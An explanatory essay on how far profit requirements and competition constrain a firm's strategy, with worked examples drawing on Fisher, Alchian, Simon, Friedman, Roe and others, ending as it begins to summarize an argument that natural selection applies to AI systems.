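# How far profit and competitive advantage determine strategy, and what they leave for people to choose

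## What survival requires of a firm and what it leaves unsettled

A firm's strategy is what it chooses to sell, to whom, over what period and at what risk. The need for profit limits those choices, because a firm that cannot pay its workers, suppliers and lenders eventually closes. Competition limits them further, because customers can take their money to a rival. Economists and strategy researchers have disagreed since at least the 1950s about how much choice remains. Some hold that firms in the same industry can prosper with quite different plans and purposes, while others hold that competition eventually leaves them only one plan worth following. AI systems that find cheaper methods or better plans could give firms more choice or less.

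Part of the disagreement comes from confusing the condition a firm must meet to survive with the aim it pursues.

### The condition and the aim

In its weakest form, the survival criterion requires only that the money coming into a firm cover the money going out. The finance professor Aswath Damodaran (2026) writes in *Data Update 6 for 2026* that a business that fails to make money cannot last long, however great its products or noble its mission. He also thinks that making money is too low a standard, since investors could have put the same capital to work elsewhere.

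Investors will fund a firm only if they expect to earn at least the required return, which is set by what they could earn elsewhere on investments of similar risk. Analysts estimate it as the cost of capital, an average of the return that shareholders expect and the rate that lenders charge, weighted by each group's share of the firm's funding. For American advertising firms, NYU Stern's *Cost of Equity and Capital (US)* (2026) gives a cost of equity of 9.35%, an after-tax cost of debt of 3.97% and a mix of about 71% equity to 29% debt, which comes to 7.81%. The figure for airlines is 6.72%. Most firms fall within a fairly narrow range. *Data Update 5 for 2026* (Damodaran, 2026) places 80% of listed American firms between 5.26% and 9.88%, and 80% of listed firms worldwide between 6.28% and 11.66%.

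Managers sometimes require a higher return on new investments than their investors do. In a survey by AFP, a professional body for corporate finance staff, 62% of organizations used their calculated cost of capital as the standard minimum return for a new investment, and 38% set the minimum above it. So a firm that rejects a project because its return is too low may be applying its own policy rather than a market requirement.

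In their survey of the theory, *Market Competition and Selection*, Blume and Easley (2007) describe two ways in which firms that miss the criterion can fail. A firm that funds its operations from past earnings disappears once losses have used those earnings up, while one that relies on outside investors disappears when it can no longer raise or keep capital. The return a firm needs to survive differs between the two cases. A firm that earns 6 a year on capital of 100 while investors require 8 is not losing money, so it may carry on for decades if it finances itself and its owners are content. If it has to raise money for a new factory, however, it will struggle to do so. Both routes are part of market selection, the process by which profitable firms grow or attract imitators and unprofitable ones shrink or close.

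Profit maximization is an aim, and it demands more than survival does. A firm that maximizes profit chooses the plan with the highest expected discounted profit. "Expected" means averaged over the possible outcomes, with the likelier ones counting for more, and "discounted" means that a dollar due in ten years counts for less than a dollar today. If π(t) is the profit in year t and r is the discount rate, the firm picks the plan with the largest expected sum of π(t)/(1+r)^t. A plan only has to be good enough to meet the survival criterion, but to maximize profit it must be at least as good as every other available plan.

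### Five plans

Suppose a firm has capital of 100, its investors require 8 a year, and its managers have found five plans, which return 12, 11, 10, 9 and 6. The first four return at least 8, so they make up the viable set. This set contains all the strategies that meet the survival criterion, given what rivals do. The definition mentions rivals because returns can change even if the firm does nothing. The table shows what happens if rivals improve and every return falls by 3, or if a new technology raises every return by 3.

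| Plan | At the outset | Rivals improve | New technology |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12 | 9 | 15 |
| B | 11 | 8 | 14 |
| C | 10 | 7 | 13 |
| D | 9 | 6 | 12 |
| E | 6 | 3 | 9 |
| Viable plans | 4 | 2 | 5 |

A profit maximizer picks plan A in every column. A firm that only has to survive can choose among four plans at the outset, two after its rivals improve, and all five with the new technology. The most it can give up each year for something other than profit is the gap between the best return and the required one, which is 4 at the outset, 1 after rivals improve, and 7 with the new technology. Investors can also change the firm's options by changing the return they require. If they began to require 10, plan D would drop out even though the product and the customers were the same.

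AI could therefore narrow the viable set or widen it. A firm is in the middle column if its rivals use AI to undercut its prices, and in the right-hand column if it uses AI to cut its own costs, though perhaps only until its rivals do the same. If every firm in the industry gains 3 and competition then forces them to pass all of it on to customers as lower prices, returns and the viable set end up where they began.

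In a real industry, rivals seldom hurt every plan equally, as they do in this example. They do the most harm to plans that resemble their own. If their improvement took 5 from plan A and nothing from plan D, plan A, the most profitable, would fall to 7 and no longer be viable, while the more modest plan D would stay at 9. The number of viable plans also doesn't show how different they are. Plans A to D might be four ways of pricing the same shoe, or they might be a shoe factory, a repair shop, a school for cobblers and a museum.

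### Fisher's separation result

In *The Theory of Interest*, the American economist Irving Fisher (1930) described a case in which profit alone settles what to do. An imaginary landowner can use a piece of land for mining, farming or forestry. Mining yields $2,000 in the first year and $200 less each year after that, until the mine is exhausted after ten years. Farming yields $450 a year forever. Forestry yields nothing for two years, then $300, then $400, and then $500 a year forever. Fisher assumed that the owner knows all these sums in advance and can borrow or lend any amount at the market rate of interest.

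Fisher compared the three by computing their present values. The present value of a stream of income is the sum that could supply the same payments if lent out today at the market rate. At 5%, mining has the highest present value.

| Use of the land | Present value at 5% | At 4.5% | At 4% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mining | $9,110 | $9,280 | $9,450 |
| Farming | $9,000 | $10,000 | $11,250 |
| Forestry | $8,820 | $9,920 | $11,300 |

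An owner who wants a steady income does better by mining and lending out part of the proceeds than by farming. In the first year he keeps $455.50 of his $2,000 and lends the rest, and he continues this way until the mine is empty. By then his loans have grown to $9,110, which at 5% pay him $455.50 a year forever, against $450 from the farm. A patient owner who likes the forest's late payments can lend more at the start and get $310 in the third year, $413 in the fourth and $516 a year thereafter, each a little more than the forest would have paid. An impatient owner can spend the mine's early income as it arrives, or borrow against the later years and spend that as well.

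All three owners choose the mine. Their patience affects how much they lend or borrow but not how they use the land, so economists call the two decisions separate. The use they choose does depend on the interest rate. At 4.5% they all farm, and at 4% they all plant trees, because a lower rate makes distant income worth more today.

Fisher called his own assumption about borrowing "a violent one". An owner whose only wealth is a young forest and who cannot borrow against it would have to sell some of it or starve, so he may sensibly choose a use with a lower present value that pays him sooner. Fisher still thought that a business owner with access to loans could, to a considerable extent, choose by present value and use finance to adjust the timing of his income.

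His result concerns what owners would want, not what competition forces them to do. A man who owns the land outright and likes farming can stay in business as a farmer, even though farming is second best and he gives up $5.50 a year. If other bidders had pushed the land's price up to its value as a mine, and he had borrowed the full $9,110 to buy it, he would owe $455.50 a year in interest and earn only $450 from his crops, so he would fail. Competition for the land would then leave him only one way to survive, which is to put it to its most profitable use, so the survival criterion and profit maximization would require the same choice.

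Owners may also disagree about whether the firm should maximize its market value, as well as about timing. Hart and Zingales (2017), in *Companies Should Maximize Shareholder Welfare Not Market Value*, point out that a firm's shareholders all favor the highest market value only under demanding conditions, including perfect competition. A General Motors shareholder who is about to buy a car may prefer low prices to high profits, and one who works at the company may prefer high wages.

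Hart and Zingales are mainly interested in shareholders who care about damage to other people. Suppose plan A returns 12 but does damage of 3 to outsiders, while plan B returns 11 and does none. Let λ be the weight, between 0 and 1, that a shareholder gives to the damage. In Hart and Zingales's model, the shareholder votes for B when its profit exceeds A's profit minus λ times the damage. Here that means 11 > 12 − 3λ, so anyone with a λ above one third votes for B. The size of the shareholding doesn't affect the vote, because it multiplies both sides. Both plans clear the required return of 8, so the firm's survival doesn't depend on which one it chooses.

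If the damage were only 1, no shareholder would vote for B, because they would do at least as well to take the extra profit and give it to a good cause themselves. This is the same reasoning as Fisher's separation, in which the company earns as much as possible and its shareholders then spend the money as they like. The argument fails when the harm costs more to undo than to avoid, or when nobody outside the company can undo it.

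### Choices said to remain open

Once certainty and perfect lending are gone, and as long as more than one plan is viable, people who think that profit leaves firms some freedom usually have choices like these in mind:

- Market position: a builder can put up cheap frame houses or durable stone ones.
- Product line: the owner of a building can run it as offices, apartments or a warehouse.
- Time horizon: a landowner can open a mine that pays at once or plant trees that pay nothing for years.
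- Risk: a manufacturer can put its money into an untried product or into a small improvement to one that already sells.
- Side constraints, meaning limits that a firm keeps even when breaking them would raise profit: a retailer can refuse to stock high-capacity gun magazines that its customers would buy.

The retailer example comes from Hart and Zingales, who discuss Walmart's sales of such magazines. Some Walmart shareholders, including Trinity Church, sought a shareholder vote on a proposal that the board oversee the sale of products that especially endanger public safety. In the five-plan example, a firm that rules out plan A on principle falls back on plan B and gives up 1 a year, which it can afford at first. After its rivals improve, plan B returns exactly 8, and a firm that also ruled out B on principle would have no viable plan left.

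Risk complicates the idea of maximizing profit. One plan might have an even chance of returning 24 or nothing, an average of 12, while another returns 9 for certain. Alchian (1950), in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory*, held that it is nonsense to ask which of two such plans is the maximum, since each is a spread of possible outcomes and only one outcome will occur. A manager can prefer one spread to the other, but ranking them by their averages ignores how wide they are. The definition of profit maximization given above ranks them this way, so it favors the gamble. If a firm with no reserves follows it, the firm has an even chance of earning nothing in its first year.

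Fisher's result counts most directly against including time horizon on the list. Where borrowing is easy and the future is fairly predictable, an owner's patience is a poor reason for choosing a slow project over a fast one. It becomes a better reason as borrowing gets harder, because the owner then has to live on the project's income as it arrives.

People disagree about how many of these choices are really open. One view is that survival is a loose constraint. A firm has to make a profit but, as Alchian argued, not the largest possible profit, and its owners and managers decide the rest. The opposing view is that competition leaves only one workable strategy, because, as Milton Friedman argued in 1953, maximizing profit roughly sums up what it takes to survive. A third view is that competition governs means, such as methods, costs and prices, but leaves people free to decide their final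 ends, including what the profit is for.

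## The view that profit is a constraint and not an instruction

People who see survival as a loose constraint give different reasons. Some say nobody can know in advance which plan will earn the most. Others say that a firm can survive without earning the most, that owners rank the same plans differently, or that a new firm often has several equally promising strategies. Better forecasting would weaken some of these arguments much more than others.

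### Alchian on uncertainty and survival

Alchian's 1950 argument starts from the premise that managers cannot foresee the future and that many of their problems have too many variables for anyone to solve, even when a best answer exists. Each action they consider therefore has a range of possible results, and these ranges overlap.

Suppose plan W is equally likely to return −6, 12 or 30 on capital of 100, and plan N is equally likely to return 8, 9 or 10. Plan W has the higher average return, 12 against 9, but it also has a one-in-three chance of returning less than plan N, so the choice between them depends on the rule the manager applies.

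| Rule | Plan W | Plan N | Preferred plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest average return | 12 | 9 | W |
| Highest possible return | 30 | 10 | W |
| Best worst case | −6 | 8 | N |
| Best chance of earning at least 8 | 2 in 3 | Certain | N |

Alchian accepted that an owner could rank such spreads with a preference function, a formula that turns each spread into a single score. One simple score is m − kv, where m is the average return, v is the variance (the average squared distance from m), and k measures how much the owner dislikes variation. Plan W has a variance of 216 and plan N one of about 0.67, so plan W scores higher if k is below roughly 0.014 and plan N does if k is above that. The value of k depends on the owner, not on the plans. Ranking plans by their averages alone, which Alchian rejected, amounts to setting k at zero without giving a reason.

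For some investors, zero is close to right. Someone with equal stakes in 100 independent plans like W would earn an average of about 9 to 15 in most years, so they have good reason to look mainly at averages. A firm that can follow only one such plan lacks this protection. In a model by Dutta and Radner, firms that maximize the expected payout to their owners all eventually fail.

Alchian thought positive profits were enough for a firm to survive. These profits go to firms that do better than their actual competitors. He compared this to a race, which the fastest runner wins even if everyone loafs.

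Suppose three bakeries can make a loaf for $2.00, $2.20 and $2.60, and the price is $2.40. The first two make money and the third closes. Another method would cost $1.50 a loaf, but it does the two survivors no harm until someone tries it. If a newcomer adopts it and the price falls to $1.70, both will lose money unless they change their methods. How much choice a firm has therefore depends on what its rivals have tried. Alchian knew that positive profits and maximum profits would be the same under perfect competition, but he thought the assumption of perfect competition very implausible.

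Alchian expected surviving firms to look alike, because managers who cannot work out the best action tend to copy firms that have done well. He explained conventional markups, standard accounting ratios and "proper" advertising policies as results of this copying. An industry may therefore be fairly uniform even though many other plans would have covered their costs. Imperfect copies, however, sometimes turn out to be useful innovations.

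A firm's long life also doesn't prove that its plan was good, whether the plan was unusual or conventional. Alchian borrowed an example from the French mathematician Émile Borel, in which two million Parisians pair off and toss coins once a second for eight hours a day. Each pair stops when both players have won the same number of tosses. After ten years about a hundred pairs would still be playing, and if the players left the game to their heirs, about a dozen would remain after a thousand years.

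Kenneth Waltz, a theorist of international relations, reasoned similarly about states. *Theory of International Politics* (1979) compares the international system to a market. No government stands above the states, so each has to look after its own survival, and this pushes them to copy successful rivals, especially in military matters. But Waltz did not claim to explain each government's foreign policy. Replying to critics in 1986, he wrote that structures "shape and shove" states without determining what they do, because domestic causes also matter and some governments successfully resist the pressure. He also observed that states disappear much less often than firms, which suggests that competition leaves governments more room for error than it leaves managers.

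### Profit as one requirement among several

The management writer Peter Drucker argued in *The Practice of Management* (1954) that the purpose of a business is to create a customer, not to make a profit. He called profitability "a limiting factor" on business activity, but he still thought that a business needed profit to survive and that profit was the ultimate test of how well it had performed.

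Drucker's required minimum profit was high. According to Mohri's critical essay *Neo-Fordism* (1959), it had to cover the replacement of equipment, obsolescence, market risk and uncertainty, and also let the firm pay its taxes and raise capital for expansion. Drucker added that when managers thought these risks through, the minimum was often higher than the most they were then earning. If a firm needs 12 to survive and its best plan returns 10, calling profit a constraint gives its managers no freedom.

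Mohri, a professor of business administration in Japan, objected that if profit is desirable, a rational firm will go on seeking it beyond the required minimum, and that Drucker never clearly explained why it should stop. Mohri is right that a required minimum allows a firm to maximize profit, but it doesn't oblige the firm to do so. People need a certain income to live on and would usually like more, yet many take a lower-paid job because they prefer the work. Mohri also argued that if profit is the ultimate test of a firm's performance, it must be the firm's purpose too. This is less convincing, since sales may be the best test of a novel's popularity even if the novelist wrote it for some other reason.

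Drucker also thought that emphasizing profit could endanger a business. In *The Daily Drucker*, he warned that managers who look only at profit push the products that are easiest to sell, neglect those that tomorrow's customers will want, and spend too little on research and equipment. His warning applies to managers who maximize this year's profit. A manager who maximized discounted profit over the firm's life would pay for research whenever its expected returns justified the cost.

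Drucker did not think that managers could pursue whatever they liked. As Mohri points out, he derived the purpose of creating customers from what a firm needs to survive and prosper, not from anyone's preferences. He also did not always describe management as balancing several aims. Time's *Getting Past the Great Ideological Divide in Business Today* quotes a passage in which he approved of companies that "maximize the wealth-producing capacity of the enterprise". His work therefore supports distrust of short-term profit better than it supports the idea that a firm may choose its own ends.

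Herbert Simon, an American economist and political scientist, went further and questioned whether an organization has one goal at all. In *On the Concept of Organizational Goal* (1964), he argued that a decision usually has to satisfy several requirements, and that people call one of them "the goal" largely for convenience. Inamura (稲村, 1972), in *On the Organizational Concept of Objective of the Firm*, illustrates this with Simon's example of choosing a diet. A person can look for the cheapest diet that is nutritious enough, or for a nutritious diet that is cheap enough. Either way, the diet has to meet both requirements. On this view, profit is one requirement a firm has to meet, alongside others such as quality, wages and delivery times.

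The argument depends on people accepting an option that is good enough rather than looking for the best one. Suppose one diet costs $5 a day and supplies 50 grams of protein, a second costs $6 and supplies 60, and a third costs $8 and supplies 80. Someone who wants at least 60 grams for at most $8 can choose the second or the third. Someone who wants the cheapest diet with at least 60 grams has to choose the second, and someone who wants the most protein for $8 has to choose the third. Whether people call cost or protein the goal makes no difference if they accept any diet that meets both requirements, but minimizing cost or maximizing protein leaves them only one choice.

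Simon thought that people usually settle for an option that is good enough. *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955) describes a decision maker who examines options one at a time and accepts the first that reaches an aspiration level, the result the person regards as satisfactory. But Simon also suggested that this level rises when satisfactory options are easy to find and falls when they are scarce, so that few satisfactory options eventually remain. Managers who raised their profit target every time they met it could therefore move toward the most profitable plan they knew of without ever setting out to maximize profit.

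A requirement can also guide the search for options or serve only to check them afterward. Simon's example was a chess player who first looks for moves that put pressure on the opponent and then rejects those that invite a strong counterattack. Similarly, an engineer might begin with a machine that seems worth building and later check whether it would pay, while a finance director begins with whatever would pay best. They might both approve the same machine, but the finance director might never have thought of it. When profit is only a check, people's other interests have more influence on which plans a firm considers.

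Richard Cyert and James March, who worked in the same tradition as Simon, described a firm's goals as the result of bargaining inside it. Inamura lists the five main goals in their account: production, inventory, sales, market share and profit. Each is a separate requirement, and none has a fixed priority over the others. Augier (2009), in *Cyert, March and the Carnegie School*, adds that such goals are sometimes incommensurable, meaning that there is no common scale for trading one against another.

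Inamura was not persuaded. He argued, along Marxist lines, that a list like this shows what managers think about, while the purpose of a capitalist firm remains profit. His objection works well for inventory and sales, because few firms want a full warehouse for its own sake, but less well when owners knowingly accept a lower return to get something else they want. Many economists also saw little use in the new approach. Simon recalled in his Nobel lecture that one of them, Edward Mason, had doubted whether it was much better for economic analysis than the older idea of the entrepreneur.

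### Owners who cannot trade a risk

Finance theory offers an answer to Alchian's question about which spread of outcomes is best. If people can trade every kind of risk, market prices show what each possible outcome is worth, and owners can rank plans by market value whatever their own feelings about risk. The answer fails when markets are incomplete, meaning there are some risks that nobody can trade.

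Suppose Ana and Ben own a firm together. Plan P would pay each of them $16 in a wet year and $4 in a dry one, while Plan Q would pay each $6 in a wet year and $12 in a dry one. Wet and dry years are equally likely, and the interest rate is zero. Ana also has a farm that does badly in dry years, so a dollar paid only if the year is dry is worth 60 cents to her today, and a dollar paid only if it is wet is worth 40 cents. Ben has a seaside hotel that does badly in wet years, so the wet-year dollar is worth 60 cents to him and the dry-year dollar 40 cents.

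The value of a plan to any owner i is the sum of q(i,s) × y(s) over the possible states of the world s, where y(s) is what the plan pays in state s and q(i,s) is what a dollar in that state is worth to that owner today.

| | Value of plan P | Value of plan Q |
|---|---|---|
| To Ana, who cannot insure | 0.4 × 16 + 0.6 × 4 = 8.8 | 0.4 × 6 + 0.6 × 12 = 9.6 |
| To Ben, who cannot insure | 0.6 × 16 + 0.4 × 4 = 11.2 | 0.6 × 6 + 0.4 × 12 = 8.4 |
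| To both, if wet-year and dry-year dollars each trade at 50 cents | 10 | 9 |

Without a market in weather risk, Ana wants plan Q and Ben wants plan P. They agree on the probabilities and on what each plan would pay, so better forecasts of the firm's profits would not resolve their disagreement.

With such a market, both favor plan P. Ana can sell 10 of her wet-year dollars for 5 and use the 5 to buy 10 dry-year dollars, which leaves her with 6 in a wet year and 14 in a dry one, compared with 6 and 12 under plan Q. She can let the firm follow the more valuable plan and adjust her own risk separately, much as Fisher's landowner adjusted the timing of his income.

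Sanford Grossman and Joseph Stiglitz, in *On Value Maximization and Alternative Objectives of the Firm* (1977), studied when shareholders would agree on what their firm should do. They identified two important conditions. Investors must be able to reproduce the effects of any new plan with securities they can already trade, and the firm must be too small for its decisions to change the prices investors face. Where these conditions fail, shareholders may disagree, and some may not want the firm to maximize its market value.

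In practice the disagreement is often milder than Ana and Ben's, because shareholders can sell. If outsiders would pay Ana 10.5 for her stake under plan P and only 9 under plan Q, she does best to support plan P and then sell, even though she would prefer plan Q if she had to keep her stake. Oliver Hart, in *On Shareholder Unanimity in Large Stock Market Economies* (1979), showed that shareholders can agree on maximizing market value when each firm is small relative to the whole economy. Incomplete markets therefore leave owners more to decide in family firms and start-ups, where selling a stake is difficult, than in widely held companies. Even when owners have this choice, Ana and Ben each have a clear favorite, and the result depends on which of them controls the firm.

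### Founders with several promising strategies

*Strategy for Start-Ups* (2018), by the entrepreneurship researchers Joshua Gans, Erin Scott and Scott Stern, describes founders who can take the same idea to market in several promising ways. It sorts these options by two decisions: whether to cooperate with established firms or compete with them, and whether to rely on controlling the idea or on getting to market quickly.

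Suppose a founder has invented a cheap sensor that detects leaking pipes. The two decisions give four strategies.

| | Control the idea | Move quickly |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate with established firms | License the patent to boiler makers | Supply a leak-warning service to insurers |
| Compete with established firms | Build a new system that links households, plumbers and insurers | Sell a simple version to renters whom existing suppliers ignore |

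The founder would like to try all four and keep the best, but each serious trial makes the others harder. Boiler makers who have seen the design may copy it if the founder later decides to compete with them. A team of licensing lawyers is little use for selling to renters, and money spent on one trial can't be spent on the next. Founders can learn something from interviews and small experiments, but they usually have to commit to a strategy to find out how well it works, and by then some of the alternatives are gone.

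Gans, Scott and Stern advise founders to work out more than one plausible strategy before they commit. If several still look about equally good, founders may choose the one that best suits their values and their reasons for starting the company. An inventor who wants to keep doing research might license the sensor, while one who is angry about how landlords treat tenants might sell it to renters.

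Strategies that look equally promising beforehand can still have very different results. In the late 1990s the American online grocer Webvan set out to replace supermarkets with its own warehouses and delivery vans, while its rival Peapod worked with existing grocery chains. Investors valued Webvan at several billion dollars when it went public in 1999, and it went bankrupt in 2001. Peapod nearly failed too, but it survived as part of the Dutch grocery group Ahold. Webvan's very fast expansion may have caused its failure, so the failure doesn't prove that competing with supermarkets was the wrong strategy. But although Webvan's founders were free to choose that strategy, it doesn't follow that the alternatives would have served them equally well.

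### Ignorance and ties

Even if no one can identify the most profitable plan, it doesn't follow that people are free to choose. In one of Alchian's examples, thousands of travelers leave Chicago by roads they have picked at random, and only one of the roads has gas stations. None of them knows which road it is, so they have no known reason to prefer any road. But only that road is viable, because everyone who takes another soon runs out of gas.

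With a map, the travelers would all take the road with the gas stations. If two roads had equally good stations, the travelers could still choose either. Better forecasting works the same way. It removes choices that people have only because they don't know which plan is best, and it leaves the choice between plans that are equally good.

Alchian had met the first situation at RAND, a research organization that worked mainly for the US Air Force. Levallois (2008), in *One Analogy Can Hide Another*, traces his ideas about uncertainty to this work. Alchian studied the production of 22 types of military airplane from the Second World War and tested the equation that contractors used to predict labor costs:

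log₁₀ m = a + b log₁₀ N

Here m is the direct labor needed per pound of the Nth airplane, and a and b are numbers estimated from earlier production. Because workers get faster with practice, b is negative. On what engineers called an 80% curve, each doubling of the number built cuts the labor needed per pound to 80% of what it was. If the hundredth airplane takes 10 hours per pound, the two-hundredth takes 8 and the four-hundredth 6.4.

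For a run of 1,000 airplanes, the predictions missed by an average of 25%. Alchian concluded that planners could not choose reliably between two programs unless the predicted costs differed by more than the likely error. If one program seemed likely to cost $100 million and another $110 million, the planners had no sound basis for preferring the first. One might still have been much cheaper, and with an error of 2% they could probably have told which. They would then no longer have been free to pick either, at least as far as cost was concerned.

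RAND also met a disagreement that no forecast could have settled, about how much money an aircrew's lives were worth. In January 1950 it presented the Air Force with a study of long-range bombing systems. According to Levallois, the study compared how much money, how many pounds of aircraft and how many aircrews each system would lose or use up for a given amount of damage to the target. RAND relied mostly on money, largely because cost was the easiest of the three to calculate. Its critics in the Air Force, nearly all of them former aircrew, were angry that the study gave human lives at best the same weight as machinery.

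Such a choice is different from a tie. In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), the philosopher Joseph Raz distinguished the two by improving one option slightly and seeing whether it became the better one. If two bombers were exactly equal, saving $1,000 on one would make it the better choice. But if one bomber is cheaper, the other protects its crews better, and an officer can't decide between them, taking another $1,000 off the cheaper one probably won't make the choice any easier.

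Profit is measured in money, so a firm that cared about nothing else would face only exact ties, which a small saving would break. Such ties are probably rare. Some uncertainty would also remain even with the best possible forecasts. Plan W might return −6, 12 or 30 for reasons nobody can predict, and the firm's owners would still have to decide how much risk they wanted. Incommensurable choices arise when the people who run a firm care about several things, as the aircrews did.

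However, the case for treating profit as a constraint doesn't depend on owners being ignorant of returns or on plans being equally profitable. In the earlier example of five plans, the owners know every return and can still choose a viable plan that isn't the most profitable. This argument relies on Alchian's claim that survival requires positive profits, and it would hold even if his claim that nobody can identify the best plan stopped being true.

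Better forecasting can still affect which viable strategy the owners choose, in two ways. Rivals who use forecasts to find cheaper methods can shrink the viable set. Even if the set doesn't change, forecasts show the owners how much money their preference costs them. A founder who can't tell which of two strategies will earn more can follow her values without knowingly giving up profit. Once a reliable forecast puts the difference at 2 a year, she can still follow them, but she and her investors have to decide whether doing so is worth the money.

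## The view that competition leaves one workable strategy

Alchian's two surviving bakeries could keep their middling methods because nobody had tried the best one. People who think that competition leaves firms little choice expect somebody to try it eventually. If this happens often enough, the viable set shrinks until it holds only the most profitable plan, and firms must maximize profit to survive.

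### Friedman's argument from survival

Milton Friedman gave the best-known version of this argument in *The Methodology of Positive Economics* (1953). Economists had asked managers how they set prices and output, and many managers had answered that they never made the calculations that the theory of profit maximization describes. Friedman thought this did not matter. An expert billiard player makes good shots without working out the geometry, yet an observer can predict the shots by assuming that he does. In the same way, Friedman argued, firms act as if they maximized profit, and he explained why in four steps:

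1. Managers may decide by any method at all, including "habitual reaction, random chance, or whatnot".
2. Some methods happen to produce the same behavior as a well-informed attempt to maximize profit. Firms that use them prosper and gain the resources to expand.
3. Other firms tend to lose resources, and they can stay in business only if somebody outside keeps adding more.
4. The firms that remain are therefore mostly ones whose behavior fits profit maximization, whatever their managers think they are doing.

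Suppose half of an industry's capital belongs to firms with a habit that earns 12% a year, and half to firms with a habit that earns 8%. All of them reinvest everything they earn. The table shows the share of capital held by firms with the better habit over time. In the second column, firms never change their habits. In the third, one firm in ten picks its habit again each year by tossing a coin. In the fourth, all firms do this every year.

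| Years | No firm changes its habit | One in ten tosses a coin each year | Every firm tosses a coin each year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 20 | 67% | 57% | 50% |
| 50 | 86% | 58% | 50% |
| 100 | 97% | 58% | 50% |

When firms keep their habits, those with the better habit take over almost the whole industry, as Friedman expected, but only after a century. Even then, the firms with the poorer habit stay open because they earn the 8 that their investors require. They will close only if the better firms' growth pushes prices down until the poorer habit earns less than 8. In 1951, the economist Stephen Enke had similarly expected only firms at or near the best plan to survive in the long run, provided that firms actively competed with one another.

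### What has to be passed on

The other two columns illustrate an objection that the economist Sidney Winter raised in *Economic "Natural Selection" and the Theory of the Firm* (1964). Market selection can spread a successful behavior only if the firms that succeed with it keep it as they grow. A manager who makes a large profit by deciding at random has more money the next year but no tendency to repeat the decision. Friedman had allowed that managers might decide at random, but his argument fails completely when they do. It works poorly even when most firms are consistent. If one firm in ten tosses a coin each year, the better habit never holds more than 58% of the capital.

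Winter and Richard Nelson later proposed, in *An Evolutionary Theory of Economic Change* (1982), that firms carry forward routines, which are settled ways of doing things such as setting a price or training a new employee. Routines can last for decades, which helps Friedman's argument. But a routine that earned the most last year may be a bad one when the price of oil doubles, whereas a true profit maximizer would change course.

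The argument also depends on enough variety, since a plan that nobody tries can't drive out the others. The competitive pressure must also be strong and lasting. If the owners of the better firms spend their profits instead of reinvesting them, those firms don't expand. If new firms with poor habits keep arriving, they replace the ones that close. An industry whose products change every ten years will never reach the later rows of the table. The strength of the pressure varies between industries and has to be measured.

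In 1957, the economist Tjalling Koopmans argued that if selection is the reason for believing that firms maximize profit, economists should build their theories on selection itself, because they would then notice when it fails.

Even where Friedman's conclusion holds, firms need not all do the same thing. Suppose a street has ten shops, each with capital of 100 and a required return of 8. Each bakery earns 14 minus the number of bakeries, and each café earns 12 minus the number of cafés. With six bakeries and four cafés, every shop earns exactly 8. A baker who switched to running a café would have the fifth one and earn only 7, and a café owner who opened a seventh bakery would also earn 7. Every shop is therefore maximizing its profit and has only one workable strategy, even though the street has two kinds of shop.

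### Costly purposes and excess profit

Mark Roe, a professor of corporate law at Harvard, argued in *Corporate Purpose and Corporate Competition* (2021) that how far a company can respond to pressure to serve a wider purpose than profit depends on how much competition it faces. If a firm with strong rivals pays its workers noticeably more than their work brings in, it must raise its prices or cut its service. Customers then leave, investors hold back new capital, and the firm shrinks and may eventually disappear. A firm with weak rivals can pay the same wages out of its rents, the profit above the return that investors require, and still prosper.

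Suppose two firms each have capital of 100 and need to earn 8 a year. One has strong rivals and earns exactly 8, while the other has almost no rivals and earns 15. If each spends 2 a year on higher wages, the first falls to 6 and the second to 13, so only the second can afford it. But if better-paid workers also stay longer and save each firm 2 a year in hiring and training, the first still earns 8 and can afford the higher wages too. Strong competition therefore rules out only purposes that cost more than they bring in.

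Competition may not exclude even costly strategies if every firm in the industry has to bear the cost. Roe compared this to a tax that all of them pay. No firm then loses customers to a rival that has avoided the cost, and prices can rise to cover at least part of it. He suggested that large investment funds could organize something similar, because they often own shares in all the main firms in an industry.

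Rents can arise because competition has weakened, but also because it was fierce and one firm won. Where scale or a large network of users is a decisive advantage, an industry may end up with only one or two big firms, and Roe noted that these firms no longer have to respond so quickly to competitors. A costly purpose could therefore ruin a firm during the contest but be easy to afford afterward. But founders who put their purpose aside until they have won may spend those years hiring and promoting people who never shared it.

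Roe did not think that most markets are as harsh as the extreme case, or that most purposes cost enough to make a company fail. He found that much of the evidence, though not all, fitted his account. More profitable firms tend to share more with their employees and to do more that counts as socially responsible. Managers also can't spend rents entirely as they please, because hedge funds that want the profit for shareholders can buy a stake and press them to stop.

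Friedman's later writings are consistent with much of this. In *Capitalism and Freedom* (1962) he observed that a firm in a competitive market has so little power over prices that it makes little sense to talk of its social responsibility, whereas a monopolist does have power. In a 1970 New York Times Magazine article, which Roe took as the classic statement of the case for shareholders, Friedman argued that managers ought to pursue profit within the rules, advice they would not have needed if they had no alternative.

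### Rivalry between states

Governments have to keep up with rivals too. In *On Technological Determinism* (2015), the political scientist Allan Dafoe argued that economic and military rivalry pushes whole societies along similar paths, a thesis he called military-economic adaptationism. When a society adopts a technology or institution that makes it richer or stronger in war, it can conquer its neighbors, outproduce them or alarm them into copying it. Societies that refuse to adopt it risk losing wealth, territory or independence. Over time, the technologies and institutions that give an advantage spread, regardless of what people would have preferred.

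Japan illustrates this view. The Tokugawa shoguns, who ruled from 1603, restricted the making of guns, and for two centuries they faced no foreign threat serious enough to make them regret it. The United States sent warships in 1853 to demand access to Japanese ports. Within a few decades, rivalry with foreign powers had led Japan to build a Western-style army and navy and modern factories to supply them. It had also changed Japan's institutions, which now included conscription and a national land tax to provide the men and money.

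Dafoe's thesis concerns long periods and large groups. Historians who study a single invention often find that accidents and personal choices shaped it. Dafoe thought both accounts could be right, each at its own scale. Military and economic rivalry may explain why every industrial country built railways without explaining the width of the tracks or which towns got a station. Waltz's comparison of states with firms also suggests that a government can lag behind its rivals for a long time.

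### Two arguments about AI

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, applied the theory of natural selection to AI in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023). He used the biologist Richard Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection: members of a population differ, the differences affect how well they survive and reproduce, and offspring resemble their parents. Hendrycks argued that AI systems meet all three because developers build many kinds, people keep some and drop others, and new systems retain features of successful old ones.

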